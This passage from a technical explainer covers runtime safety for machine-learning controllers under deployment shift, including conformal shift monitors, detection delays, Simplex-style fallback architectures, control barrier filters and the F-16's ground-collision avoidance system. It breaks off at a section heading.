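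Even if every error is observed, the update can't prevent a first catastrophic one, because it responds to a miss only after it has happened. The bound above always allows at least one miss, and a larger γ only strengthens the response. Prinster and colleagues describe adaptive guarantees as most meaningful "in the long run", in contrast to weighted methods, whose guarantees hold at the time of each prediction. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that adaptive methods generally fail to give probabilistic guarantees for control. A long-run average of one error per 10,000 journeys therefore doesn't give the probability of a fatal collision on the next journey.

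Adaptive methods are more useful for frequent errors that do little harm. If the car always keeps 5 metres of spare room, a stop that ends half a metre outside its interval injures nobody and still provides information. Engineers can hold the rate of such misses near 1% through almost any shift. They still need a separate argument for how many of those misses end in a collision, because the shift can change that proportion too.

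## How does a monitor notice that the assumptions no longer hold?

Each bound so far rests on an assumption about deployment, such as exchangeability, a fixed relation between inputs and outcomes, or a cap on the likelihood ratio. A runtime monitor checks incoming data against the assumption and raises an alarm when they are inconsistent. Its designers want few false alarms, which hand control to the fallback unnecessarily, and a short detection delay, the number of steps between a shift and the alarm. They can bound the probability of a false alarm under fairly weak assumptions. The delay depends on the size of the shift, which they don't know in advance.

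### Inputs, streams and errors

The conformal alarm described earlier compares each sensor reading separately with the calibration data, so it can react to the first strange one. It doesn't need labels (observed outcomes). But it can't detect a change in how often familiar inputs occur. If icy journeys rise from 1% to 10% of the total, each one still looks like the icy journeys in the calibration data. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2023) shows that single-input detectors can miss changes that are only visible in a population of inputs.

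One detector uses unlabelled data to estimate how many inputs should pass each of ten confidence thresholds, and raises an alarm when a recent window of the input stream falls significantly short. Larger windows make such tests more sensitive but take longer to fill. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), detection rates generally rose with window size when a classifier moved from one collection of aerial images to another. Repeated testing also produces false alarms, about one every 20 windows if each window has a 5% chance of one.

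Stream monitors can't show whether a change in the inputs is harmful, and they can't detect a change that leaves the inputs looking the same, such as harder tyres on the same roads. A monitor of realised errors can do both, because it compares predictions with outcomes. But it needs labels, which may take weeks to arrive when, for example, a clinic is waiting for a diagnosis.

### Building a test martingale

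A test martingale is a running measure of evidence against an assumption. It solves the problem of repeated testing by keeping the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen δ, however long the system runs. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe the conformal version, which tests exchangeability:

1. Compute the nonconformity score of the new data point and its p-value, the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as large. Break ties at random. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.
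2. Before seeing the p-value, choose a bet h(p) whose average over that uniform distribution is 1. For example, h(p) = 1.5 − p pays out when p is small, which means that the new score is unusually large.
3. Start with M₀ = 1 and multiply by the result of each bet: Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ · h(pₜ).
4. Raise an alarm when Mₜ reaches 1/δ.

Suppose three stops in a row have p-values of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.90. The bets multiply M by 1.48, 1.40 and 0.60, so it goes from 1 to 1.48, then 2.07, then 1.24. With δ = 0.05, the alarm sounds when M reaches 20.

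The false-alarm guarantee follows from Ville's inequality, published in 1939. Suppose a gambler starts with 1 and stops when her wealth reaches 1/δ. If the data are exchangeable, every bet is fair, so her expected wealth after any number of rounds is still 1. If she reaches 1/δ with probability P, that outcome alone contributes at least P/δ to her expected wealth. P/δ therefore can't exceed 1, so P is at most δ.

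A very low δ delays the alarm only slightly. If new tyres make every stop worse than nearly all the calibration stops, each p-value is close to 0 and each bet multiplies M by almost 1.5. The alarm then sounds after about 8 stops at δ = 0.05 and about 23 at δ = 0.0001.

A late shift takes longer to detect because M usually falls before the shift arrives. Repeated fair bets usually lose money, even though average wealth stays at 1. With the bet above, M typically shrinks by about 4% per stop while nothing is wrong. After 1,000 ordinary stops, it would take about 112 extreme ones to bring M back to 1. Prinster and colleagues reduce this loss by dividing the stake among bets on small p-values, bets on large ones and no bet at all, and moving money between them as data arrive.

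They also use the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up the evidence from every possible starting time and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold c. It reacts faster to late shifts but gives a weaker guarantee, that the average time to the first false alarm is at least c observations. For a car that records 100 stops a day, c = 20,000 means an average of at least 200 days.

Both versions can raise an alarm when exchangeability fails harmlessly. Consecutive camera frames aren't exchangeable, so a martingale that treats every frame as a new data point may raise an alarm on an ordinary road. Engineers have to use less closely related data points, such as separate journeys.

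### Tolerating mild covariate shift

An ordinary conformal martingale also responds to covariate shifts that are harmless or that importance weights could correct. WATCH therefore computes weighted p-values, in which each calibration score counts in proportion to its importance weight. An alarm from the resulting martingale is evidence that the relation between input and outcome has changed, that the estimated weights are wrong, or both.

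WATCH runs two martingales in parallel. The main one starts with equal weights and uses prediction errors, so it needs outcomes. The other uses only the inputs and scores each by its distance from its nearest neighbour. When the input martingale crosses a set threshold, WATCH starts estimating weights for the main martingale with the classifier method described earlier.

Comparing the two martingales helps engineers find the cause of an alarm. If the main martingale raises an alarm while the input martingale stays low, Prinster and colleagues diagnose concept shift, as with harder tyres on familiar roads. If both are high, they diagnose a covariate shift too extreme for the weights to correct. But fitting harder tyres just as the car moves to a new region would also make both high. And a low input martingale may only mean that evidence is still accumulating.

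The false-alarm guarantee also has conditions. One is that each new data point may depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. Early versions of the paper omitted this condition, and Prinster and colleagues added it after finding a counterexample with three observations. The covariate-shift assumption that WATCH tests satisfies this condition. However, once WATCH starts estimating weights, it compares every new point with the same fixed calibration set to save computation. The theorem requires fully independent p-values, and the resulting ones are not, so the stated false-alarm probability is only approximate from then on.

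One experiment used survey data to predict medical spending and introduced a harmless covariate shift after 500 of 3,000 test points. Coverage under the standard method rose above its 90% target, yet the standard martingale raised an alarm. The weighted martingale didn't, and the weighted prediction intervals became narrower while keeping 90% coverage.

Another test used photographs with altered brightness. At the mildest level, with more than half the images clean, only the standard martingale raised an alarm. At a middle level, with 40% clean, the weighted martingale rose but stayed below its threshold. It raised an alarm at the most severe level, with 30% clean. These results are averages over only five runs.

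The researchers also measured detection delays after concept shifts, over 200 runs per data set. They compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's 2022 methods, which monitor how often the prediction set misses. The table gives the average delay in labelled observations when both use weighted prediction sets. In the middle two columns, each method is allowed a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and in the last two, one false alarm every 20,000 observations on average.

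| Data set | WATCH martingale | Miss-rate test | WATCH with Shiryaev–Roberts | Miss-rate change detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH's martingale detected shift three to five times faster than the miss-rate test, probably because a p-value reflects the size of an error, while the miss-rate test records only whether the outcome fell outside the set. WATCH had little speed advantage over the change detector. Weighting had little effect on speed, since the standard and weighted martingales' average delays differed by no more than four observations. The methods also detect different things, since a change in the size of errors can trigger WATCH even if the miss rate is still acceptable.

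### Betting on the error rate

An error budget limits the rate of harm, so it is natural to test that rate directly. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, do this with a bet on each loss zₜ, a number between 0 and 1 that the monitor receives after each decision. If ε is the highest acceptable expected loss, the evidence grows by the rule

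Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ · (1 + λₜ(zₜ − ε)).

The monitor must choose the stake λₜ before it observes zₜ, and the stake must be at least 0 and below 1/ε. As long as the expected loss given the past is at most ε, each factor averages 1 or less, so Ville's inequality still limits the probability of a false alarm to δ. The data may drift in any way that meets this condition and needn't be independent. With ε = 2% and λ = 9.18, for example, each failure multiplies M by 10 and each success multiplies it by 0.82.

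Timans and colleagues set λₜ from the average m and variance v of past losses:

λₜ = (m − ε)/(v + (m − ε)²), limited to between 0 and 1/(2ε).

This rule places no bet while the average loss is below ε, which avoids wasting the stake during normal operation. But after a long good record, the average rises slowly, which delays detection. Averaging only a recent window of losses can shorten the delay, but it makes the monitor more sensitive to chance runs of errors. In the researchers' analysis, the worst-case delay also grows with the time before the shift and shrinks when the violation is larger.

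Tests of the method used image classification with a growing share of outliers, satellite images from later years than the training data, and a ship's gas turbine with a gradually wearing compressor. Both ε and δ were 10%. Raising an alarm when the average observed loss exceeded ε was fast but caused too many false alarms. Among the methods that controlled false alarms, the betting test had the shortest delays on the satellite and turbine data and followed the true risk most closely on the outlier data.

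Podkopaev and Ramdas's method instead tracks the average risk since deployment began. It raises an alarm when a lower bound on that average exceeds an upper bound on the calibration risk plus a tolerance, as summarised in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026). Uncertainty about the calibration risk can hide a real increase. Suppose a car failed in 2% of 1,000 calibration stops. Hoeffding's inequality, a common choice for the upper bound, gives 6.3% at 97.5% confidence, so a rise to 6% would go undetected even with unlimited deployment data. The Clopper–Pearson bound gives about 3.1%.

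### When labels are scarce or missing

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues replace the missing outcomes with a second model's predictions of how large the first model's errors are. These predictions needn't be accurate, as long as they roughly separate large errors from small ones. The researchers use labelled calibration data to choose a cut-off, then flag every input whose predicted error exceeds it.

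Suppose the car's error model flags 10% of calibration stops, and 2% of all calibration stops are false flags, meaning that the true error was small. If it later flags 25% of stops, at least 23% have large errors, provided false flags haven't become more common. The monitor adds margins for sampling error and raises an alarm when this lower limit rises too far above the calibration level.

The false-alarm guarantee depends on that proviso, which the monitor can't check without labels. A region with roads that look difficult but cause no trouble would violate it and could trigger a false alarm. Amoukou and colleagues report only small violations in realistic settings. A missed alarm is more dangerous. Harder tyres could cause one, because they don't change the error model's inputs, so it flags no more stops than before. A later section covers shifts that don't change the monitored data.

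On four data sets with artificial shifts, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The researchers then trained income models on 2014 census data from each US state and Puerto Rico, and applied them to the other places and to years up to 2018. The method detected only 48% of the harmful shifts, though 1.9% of its alarms were false. Detection took an average of 427 observations after the shift. The test counted any increase in error as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been small, but a miss rate of 52% would by itself use up the risk that most safety budgets allow.

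A few labels can replace the untestable assumption. Zhang and colleagues use a model to guess labels for a large set of inputs, and a small set of true labels to correct the model's bias. Suppose a clinic treats 1,100 patients in a month and follows up 100 of them, chosen at random. According to the guessed labels, the classifier is wrong for 4% of the other 1,000 patients and 5% of the 100. The follow-up shows the classifier was actually wrong for 9% of the 100. The guesses therefore understate the error rate by an estimated 4 percentage points, and the corrected estimate for the month is 4% + 4% = 8%.

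This estimate is right on average even if the guesses are bad, and the monitor keeps its false-alarm guarantee. Good guesses reduce the random variation, which allows earlier alarms. But the followed-up patients must be representative of the rest. If the clinic only learns about patients who come back, the correction will be biased.

### How long detection takes

For a system that either fails or succeeds, the shortest possible delay is easy to approximate. Suppose the failure rate rises from p to q, and an ideal test knows both rates and starts at the moment of the shift. Its best bet multiplies M by q/p after a failure and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) after a success. Each observation then adds an average of

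D = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

to the logarithm of M. The alarm sounds when that logarithm reaches ln(1/δ), so the delay is about ln(1/δ)/D.

If failures rise from 2% to 20%, D is 0.298. At δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is 3.00, so the test needs about 10 labelled observations. If failures rise only to 8%, D is 0.053 and the test needs about 57. The betting rule of Timans and colleagues places smaller bets than the ideal test, so by the same approximation it would need about 26 observations in the first case and 97 in the second, even if its estimates of the new average and variance were already correct.

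During the ideal delay, the system fails about twice after the larger shift and four or five times after the smaller one. This number doesn't fall when failures are rarer. If the failure rate rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, the ideal test needs about 2,100 observations, which again include about two failures. If each failure is a fatal collision, the alarm comes too late. Engineers would do better to monitor the frequent, harmless errors discussed in the previous section. The error budget also needs a separate share for harm that occurs before the alarm, which a later section calculates.

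*Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) reports much longer delays in a simulation of 2,000 streams of 2,000 tasks each. The failure rate rose from 2% to either 20% or 8% after the first 1,000 tasks. The monitor allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm. When it raised an alarm, a fallback with a 1% failure rate took over for the rest of the stream. After the rise to 20%, the monitor raised an alarm in every stream, with a mean delay of 55 tasks. After the rise to 8%, it did so in only 45% of streams, with a mean delay of 490 tasks.

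| Rise in failure rate | Ideal test of a 2% limit | Ideal test of a 5% limit | Simulated monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 20% | 10 | 21 | 55 |
| 2% to 8% | 57 | 371 | 490, in the 45% of streams with an alarm |

Much of the gap arises because the monitor needs evidence that the failure rate has risen above 5%, not just above 2%. A rate of 8% is much harder to distinguish from 5% than from 2%, so replacing p = 2% with p = 5% in the formula raises the ideal delay from 57 to 371 tasks.

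The new failure rate and the time of the shift are also unknown in advance. Betting on a 20% failure rate from the first task would lose almost the whole stake before the shift, and recovering it would take about another 1,000 tasks. deVadoss uses a mixture, which divides the stake among several bets so that some of it survives, but only part of the stake is then on the right bet. If that part were 1%, it would have to grow 2,000-fold instead of 20-fold. The delays would then be about 54 tasks for the large shift and 940 for the small one. This calculation is only an illustration, but it fits the results well. With 940 tasks needed on average and only 1,000 available, many streams would end without an alarm. The reported mean delay of 490 tasks excludes those streams, so it understates the typical delay.

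A monitor that tracks the average failure rate since deployment would do worse. After the large shift, the expected average takes 200 tasks to pass 5%, and after the small shift it reaches 5% only at the end of the stream.

The delays determine how much harm the monitor prevents. For the large shift, the monitor reduced the average number of failures per stream from 219.9 to 40.6. Of the remaining failures, about 20 happened before the shift, 11 during the delay and 9 under the fallback. For the small shift, failures fell only from 100.2 to 84.1, because most streams never switched to the fallback. The simulation assumes every outcome is known immediately. If labels arrived 100 tasks late, the large shift would cause about 19 more failures.

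Using the fallback also causes some loss, which deVadoss measures as a fraction of the loss from one failure. After the large shift, the monitored system had a lower total loss than the primary controller alone only if each task handled by the fallback added less than about 0.19 of a failure's loss. After the small shift, the limit was about 0.07. Above these limits, the monitor still reduces the number of failures but increases the total loss.

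## How does a Simplex architecture hand control to a verified fallback?

An alarm reduces harm only if something safer can take over. Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan presented the Simplex architecture in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software safely on a running system. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha argued more generally that a simple, verifiable component should protect the system from the faults of a complex component that engineers can't verify.

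A Simplex architecture has four parts. The primary controller, which can be a neural network or a human pilot, proposes an action at every step and does not need to be verified. A simpler fallback controller computes its own action. A decision module checks the primary's proposal, and a switch then sends one of the two actions to the machine. In the basic design, the decision module checks the machine's physical state, such as its speed and its distance from an obstacle. The next section covers designs that switch on statistical evidence of a shift.

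### The recoverable set and the switching rule

A car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to distinguish safe states from recoverable ones. A state is safe if it currently breaks no safety requirement. It is recoverable if the fallback can also keep the system safe from then on, so recoverability depends on the fallback. At 20 m/s and 30 metres from an obstacle, a car might be able to steer around it, but a fallback that only brakes will hit it.

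Let R be a set of states with two properties:

1. Every state in R is safe.
2. If the system is in R and the fallback acts for one step, the system is still in R, whatever disturbance the model allows.

At each step, the decision module uses the model to predict every state that the primary's proposed action could lead to. If all of them are in R, it accepts the proposal. Otherwise, the fallback acts.

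We can prove by induction that this keeps the system safe. Suppose the system starts in R and is still in R at some later step. If the decision module accepts the proposal, the next state is in R because the module checked this before accepting. If it rejects the proposal, the next state is in R by the second property. The system is therefore in R at every step, and every state in R is safe. For a machine that moves continuously, engineers must also show that it stays safe between steps.

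The proof holds for any primary controller. If a camera delivers images unlike any in the training data, the primary may propose worse actions, but the decision module will reject the dangerous ones. Deployment shift in the primary's inputs therefore reduces performance rather than safety. Engineers can also replace the primary without repeating the proof.

They still have to verify that R has both properties and that the decision module and switch apply the rule correctly and on time. They also need evidence that the model covers the machine's real behaviour and that the measured state is accurate. A later section covers false measurements.

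### The switching distance for a braking car

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, and its fallback brakes at 5 m/s². The car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The decision module must switch to the fallback before the car is 40 metres from the obstacle, because it checks only every 0.1 seconds and the primary controller might accelerate between checks.

If the primary can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², the car could travel 2.01 metres before the next check and reach 20.2 m/s. Braking from that speed takes another 40.8 metres, so the fallback must take over by about 42.8 metres. This threshold allows for the worst proposal the primary could make. A decision module that simulates the actual proposal can sometimes wait longer, for example until 42 metres if the primary proposes a constant speed.

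On a slippery surface, the brakes may provide only 3 m/s² of deceleration, so the car needs 66.7 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If the fallback takes over 42.8 metres from the obstacle, the car hits it at about 12 m/s (43 km/h). Every component has worked as designed, but the world model wrongly assumed 5 m/s² of braking.

Engineers can give the fallback a more cautious model, as Dalrymple and colleagues proposed for the backup in their autonomous vehicle, but this shrinks the recoverable set. If the model assumes braking of 1 m/s², roughly what ice allows, instead of 3 m/s², the car must switch while it has at least 206 metres of clear road ahead instead of 70. A car at this speed rarely has that much clear road in ordinary traffic, so the fallback would be in control most of the time.

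### How engineers find the recoverable set

For the car, a formula for braking distance describes R completely. Engineers can also derive such descriptions from a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from a target state that decreases while the fallback is in control. These explicit methods do most of their computation before deployment. Hobbs and colleagues note that they scale poorly to complex systems and often give a set much smaller than the true one.

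The alternative is to simulate the fallback while the system runs. The decision module predicts the fallback's whole manoeuvre, starting from the state that the primary's proposal would lead to. It accepts the proposal if the manoeuvre stays safe and ends in a state where the system can remain indefinitely. A car can end parked, an aircraft in a holding circle and a spacecraft in a safe orbit. This method works better for complex systems and changing surroundings, but its predictions are less accurate for longer manoeuvres.

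Simulating the fallback's manoeuvres in advance can miss the conditions that matter. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), by Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, considers a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. Its fallback steers towards a point on the path 1 metre ahead. The researchers ran about 1.19 million simulations of this fallback, from 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths. In the region where they relied on the fallback to bring the robot back, the simulated robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path.

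They then tested the complete system in simulation on a track with square corners, with 30 runs for each controller. The table shows the results for a trained primary controller and for one whose training they deliberately cut short.

| Controller | Largest deviation | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained primary alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Trained primary with Simplex | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
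| Undertrained primary alone | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Undertrained primary with Simplex | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
| Fallback alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |

Simplex kept the robot within the 1-metre limit, but both versions exceeded the 0.681-metre deviation found in the earlier simulations. Jäger and colleagues attribute the 0.936-metre deviation to sharp turns that those simulations hadn't covered. The fallback was therefore also subject to deployment shift, and the system stayed safe only because the limit left a margin above the simulated deviation.

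The protection also slowed the robot on this track, where it was hardly faster with the trained primary than with the fallback alone. On a gently curving track, the robot kept the primary's full speed.

### Handing control back

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) report in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that, in the original design, an unrecoverable proposal disabled the primary controller until someone turned it back on. Automatic return avoids that interruption but can cause chattering, in which control switches rapidly between the two controllers. If control returns to the primary as soon as the braking car is just inside R, the primary may accelerate again and trigger another switch a tenth of a second later. Hobbs and colleagues warn that chattering can wear out actuators and make the ride unpleasant.

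One remedy is to return control only when the system is well inside R. Phan and colleagues did this with a simulated rover that moves at up to 0.8 m/s. At top speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres. The primary gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which guarantees it several steps before another switch. Another method simulates the primary for a short time and returns control if the simulation doesn't trigger a switch.

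Jäger and colleagues instead required a minimum dwell time of 12.45 seconds under the fallback, the longest their simulated fallback took to return to the path from a state in the allowed region. This long wait helps explain the robot's low speed on the square track.

The induction proof allows switching back at any step, because one step of the fallback is enough to keep the system in R. If engineers know only that the fallback will eventually bring the system back to R, returning control too early can interrupt the recovery, so the dwell time becomes part of the safety argument.

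### Retraining the primary controller

A primary controller that regains control unchanged may repeat its mistake. The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues retrains the primary while the fallback is in control. The primary keeps proposing actions, which a simulator evaluates without sending them to the machine, and unrecoverable actions receive a large penalty. A person no longer has to correct and restart the primary, but engineers must still verify the fallback and the switching rule.

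In the rover experiment, the researchers started the system from 10,000 random positions. The fallback took over in 456 runs, during which the primary received about 71,000 training updates. They then tested the primary without Simplex from 1,000 starting positions. The number of runs with an unrecoverable proposal fell from 100 before retraining to 8 afterwards, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, so the improvement may be smaller with a different layout.

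How the primary controller learns from its rejected actions greatly affects whether it keeps proposing unrecoverable ones. For a simulated pendulum, Phan and colleagues first replaced each unrecoverable action with the fallback's action and trained the primary on the replacement. The resulting controllers still proposed unrecoverable actions in all 1,000 test runs. Controllers trained on their own rejected actions, with a penalty, did so in none.

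Their other main test used a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fallback turns the pump off. It can't remove insulin already given, so the decision module has to reject an excessive dose before the pump delivers it. A deliberately undertrained primary controller made an unrecoverable proposal in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. But the definition of "recoverable" considered only dangerously low blood sugar, so the safety guarantee doesn't rule out blood sugar rising too high, which may happen with the pump off.

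Retraining the primary controller does not invalidate the Simplex proof, because the proof does not depend on that controller. But retraining, like any controller update, can invalidate a conformal bound on the primary controller's errors.

### Checking the fallback's plan at run time

For many systems, the hardest task is verifying the fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes that task by checking each of the fallback's plans before the system relies on it. The decision module always stores one plan that it has already found to be permanently safe, meaning that the system stays safe while carrying out the plan and then repeating its last command forever.

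At each step, the process is as follows:

1. The primary proposes one command.
2. The fallback adds further commands to make a complete plan, such as "accelerate for 0.1 seconds, then brake to a stop".
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the model includes disturbances, it computes all the states the plan could reach.
4. If the plan is permanently safe, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise, the module keeps the stored plan.
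5. The system carries out the first command of the plan now in storage and keeps the rest for later.

The safety proof again uses induction. The system starts with a permanently safe plan. After the system executes one command, the rest of that plan is still permanently safe, and the decision module replaces it only with another permanently safe plan. The system therefore stays safe even if both controllers are wrong or fail to respond in time.

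Engineers no longer have to verify the fallback or work out R in advance. They still need a correct decision module, an accurate model and a safe initial plan. The check must also never approve an unsafe plan, though it may reject some safe ones. If it had even a small chance of approving an unsafe plan, each new proposal would add to the risk. The section on error budgets covers repeated proposals.

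Mehmood and colleagues first tested the design on simulated robots that cross a circle to the opposite side. They weakened both controllers by limiting their time to search for good commands. With 12 robots, the decision module rejected 10 plans. Every robot reached its target, and the smallest distance between any two was 1.724, above the required minimum of 1.7.

The second case study simulated groups of F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. The fallback used neural networks compressed from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers had analysed ACAS Xu mostly for encounters between two aircraft. The table shows the smallest separation when the networks controlled avoidance directly and when Black-Box Simplex checked their plans against a separation limit of 1,500 feet.

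| Aircraft | Networks alone | With Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The networks alone kept four aircraft safe but sent them on unnecessarily wide detours. Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft stay closer to their direct routes because it intervened only when a plan would break the limit.

With a separation only half a foot above the 1,500-foot limit, a small prediction error could put aircraft closer than the limit allows. That needn't cause a crash, because the limit is three times the 500 feet that defines a near mid-air collision. But the simulation also assumed that all 15 aircraft would follow the common plan. An outside aircraft that turned unexpectedly could make a stored plan unsafe.

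Computing time may also limit the design. Each aircraft's simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time on a laptop, and the system chose new commands every 2 seconds. If the laptop simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could look only about 7 seconds ahead in those 2 seconds. If checking a plan takes too long, the aircraft continue with the stored plan, so the delay doesn't cause an accident, but the primary controller loses control more often.

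In the simpler robot example, computing all the reachable states under uncertainty took only about 2 milliseconds for seven robots. But the range of possible positions grew over time, because a stored list of commands doesn't correct for disturbances as a working controller would. Longer plans therefore need more space around each robot.

### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

Simplex switches abruptly from the primary's action to the fallback's. A filter based on a control barrier function changes the action only as much as safety requires. As in the earlier section on controller updates, the function h is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. Hobbs and colleagues describe a filter that chooses the action u closest to the proposed one, subject to

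dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

where α(0) = 0 and α increases with h. The safety margin h may shrink quickly when it is large, but must stop shrinking when it reaches zero.

For the car, let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and a the acceleration. The margin left over after braking at 5 m/s² is h = d − v²/10. With α(h) = h per second, the condition becomes

a ≤ 5(h/v − 1).

At 20 m/s, the filter allows the full 2 m/s² of acceleration until the obstacle is 68 metres away. At 60 metres it allows no acceleration, at 50 metres it requires braking at 2.5 m/s², and at 40 metres it requires full braking. Simplex would leave the primary in control until 42.8 metres and then brake fully. The filter intervenes earlier but more smoothly, which avoids chattering. A steeper α would make it intervene later and more sharply.

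With this version, engineers don't have to verify a separate fallback controller, but they must prove that everywhere in the region, some available action satisfies the condition. For the car, full braking always does. Hobbs and colleagues still recommend a backup in case a disturbance pushes the system outside the region and the filter can't find a suitable action.

The model remains a source of error. If the road allows only 3 m/s² of braking, the filter miscalculates h and fails just as Simplex does. Engineers can require the condition to hold for every disturbance within stated limits, but the filter then intervenes earlier. They also need an extra margin if the filter acts only every 0.1 seconds, because the condition must also hold between corrections.

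### Switching delay

The braking example assumed that the fallback acts immediately. If the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to respond and the car keeps accelerating in the meantime, it could travel 8.2 metres and reach 20.8 m/s before it starts to slow down. The switching distance then rises from 42.8 to 51.4 metres. This switching delay adds to the detection delay described in the previous section.

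Malik (2026), in *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control*, proposes converting the safety margin from metres into seconds before deployment. If a margin of s metres can shrink no faster than α(s) metres per second, where α is now a bound on speed, a margin of h lasts at least

Φ(h) = ∫₀ʰ ds/α(s) seconds.

In Malik's example, one car follows another, and the bound on the closing speed means that a margin of h metres lasts at least Φ(h) = (√(16 + 16h) − 4)/8 seconds. For 10 metres, that is 1.16 seconds. The controller has to keep producing new control actions with safety certificates. It starts preparing the next action when Φ falls to L + 2Δt, where L is the longest time needed to compute, check and install the action and Δt is the time between checks. If Φ falls to Δt, the fallback takes over.

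Malik compared this rule with four others in simulation. Two rules that looked only at the distance between the cars broke the safety limit in every setting. One of them waited until the cars had reached the collision threshold, so its failure is unsurprising. The new rule and a method that simulated the cars' motion at every check both kept a margin of at least 0.44 metres. The new rule took 2 microseconds per check, while the simulation took 121. In most settings, however, the new rule's trigger never fired, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well the rule handles a late computation.

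The proof also assumes that switching to the fallback takes no time, although the example's distance limit includes 0.18 seconds for the car to react. A real design has to account for any remaining delay in the switching threshold or in the definition of the recoverable set.

### Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

The US Air Force has flown a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on F-16s since late 2014. The primary controller is the human pilot, and the fallback rolls the aircraft level and pulls up at 5g. The system repeatedly predicts the path this manoeuvre would take and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the predicted path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain, the fallback takes over until the aircraft is clear.

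In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness while turning at nearly 9g. His aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. His instructor radioed three times for him to recover. Auto GCAS took over around the third call and pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The system's designers ranked its requirements as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions", in that order. Avoiding interference ranks above preventing collisions because pilots can turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so. In a 1995 study of how late the system could act, pilots dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery wouldn't be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds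 before the last possible moment. At 400 knots, an aircraft travels about 300 metres in that time.

These priorities leave Auto GCAS with gaps that the induction proof doesn't allow. It doesn't activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues give its reliability as 98%. If this means it fails in 2 of every 100 dives that need it, it would prevent most such crashes. Commercial aviation, however, allows only about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A fallback with a 2% failure rate could meet that limit only if the primary controller needed it no more than once in 20 million flight hours.

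### The aviation standard ASTM F3269

ASTM International's standard F3269 covers such systems in unmanned aircraft. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it concentrates verification on the monitor, the fallback and the switching logic. This offers a route to certification for primary controllers that can't meet existing aviation standards. The first version was based on Simplex, and the second also allows other kinds of filter.

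F3269 allows several fallbacks in one aircraft, for example to avoid the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. Verifying each one separately isn't enough, because an aircraft might need to climb to avoid the ground but descend to avoid another aircraft. Each fallback alone could recover from that state, but no manoeuvre would avoid both hazards.

One design deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. This keeps the fallbacks separate and easier to verify, but the aircraft may enter a no-fly zone while avoiding the ground. An integrated system checks each manoeuvre against all hazards together. It can find better solutions, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that it costs much more and takes longer to develop.

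## How are a statistical monitor and a fallback joined in one guarantee?

The safety proof for a Simplex architecture assumes the decision module receives the machine's true state. Many robots estimate part of that state from camera images with a neural network, whose output can be badly wrong in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s is 35 metres from an obstacle, but rain on the lens leads its network to estimate 60 metres. The fallback should take over at 42.8 metres. Because the estimate is above that threshold, the module leaves the primary controller in charge, even though the car needs 40 metres to stop and has only 35.

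The car could instead switch when an out-of-distribution detector gives an image a high anomaly score, meaning it looks unlike the training data. But these scores are only loosely related to the size of the error, so engineers have to calibrate the threshold. The fallback also has to work without the camera. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) solves both problems in one design and bounds the risk of the whole system.

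### Planning an escape without the camera

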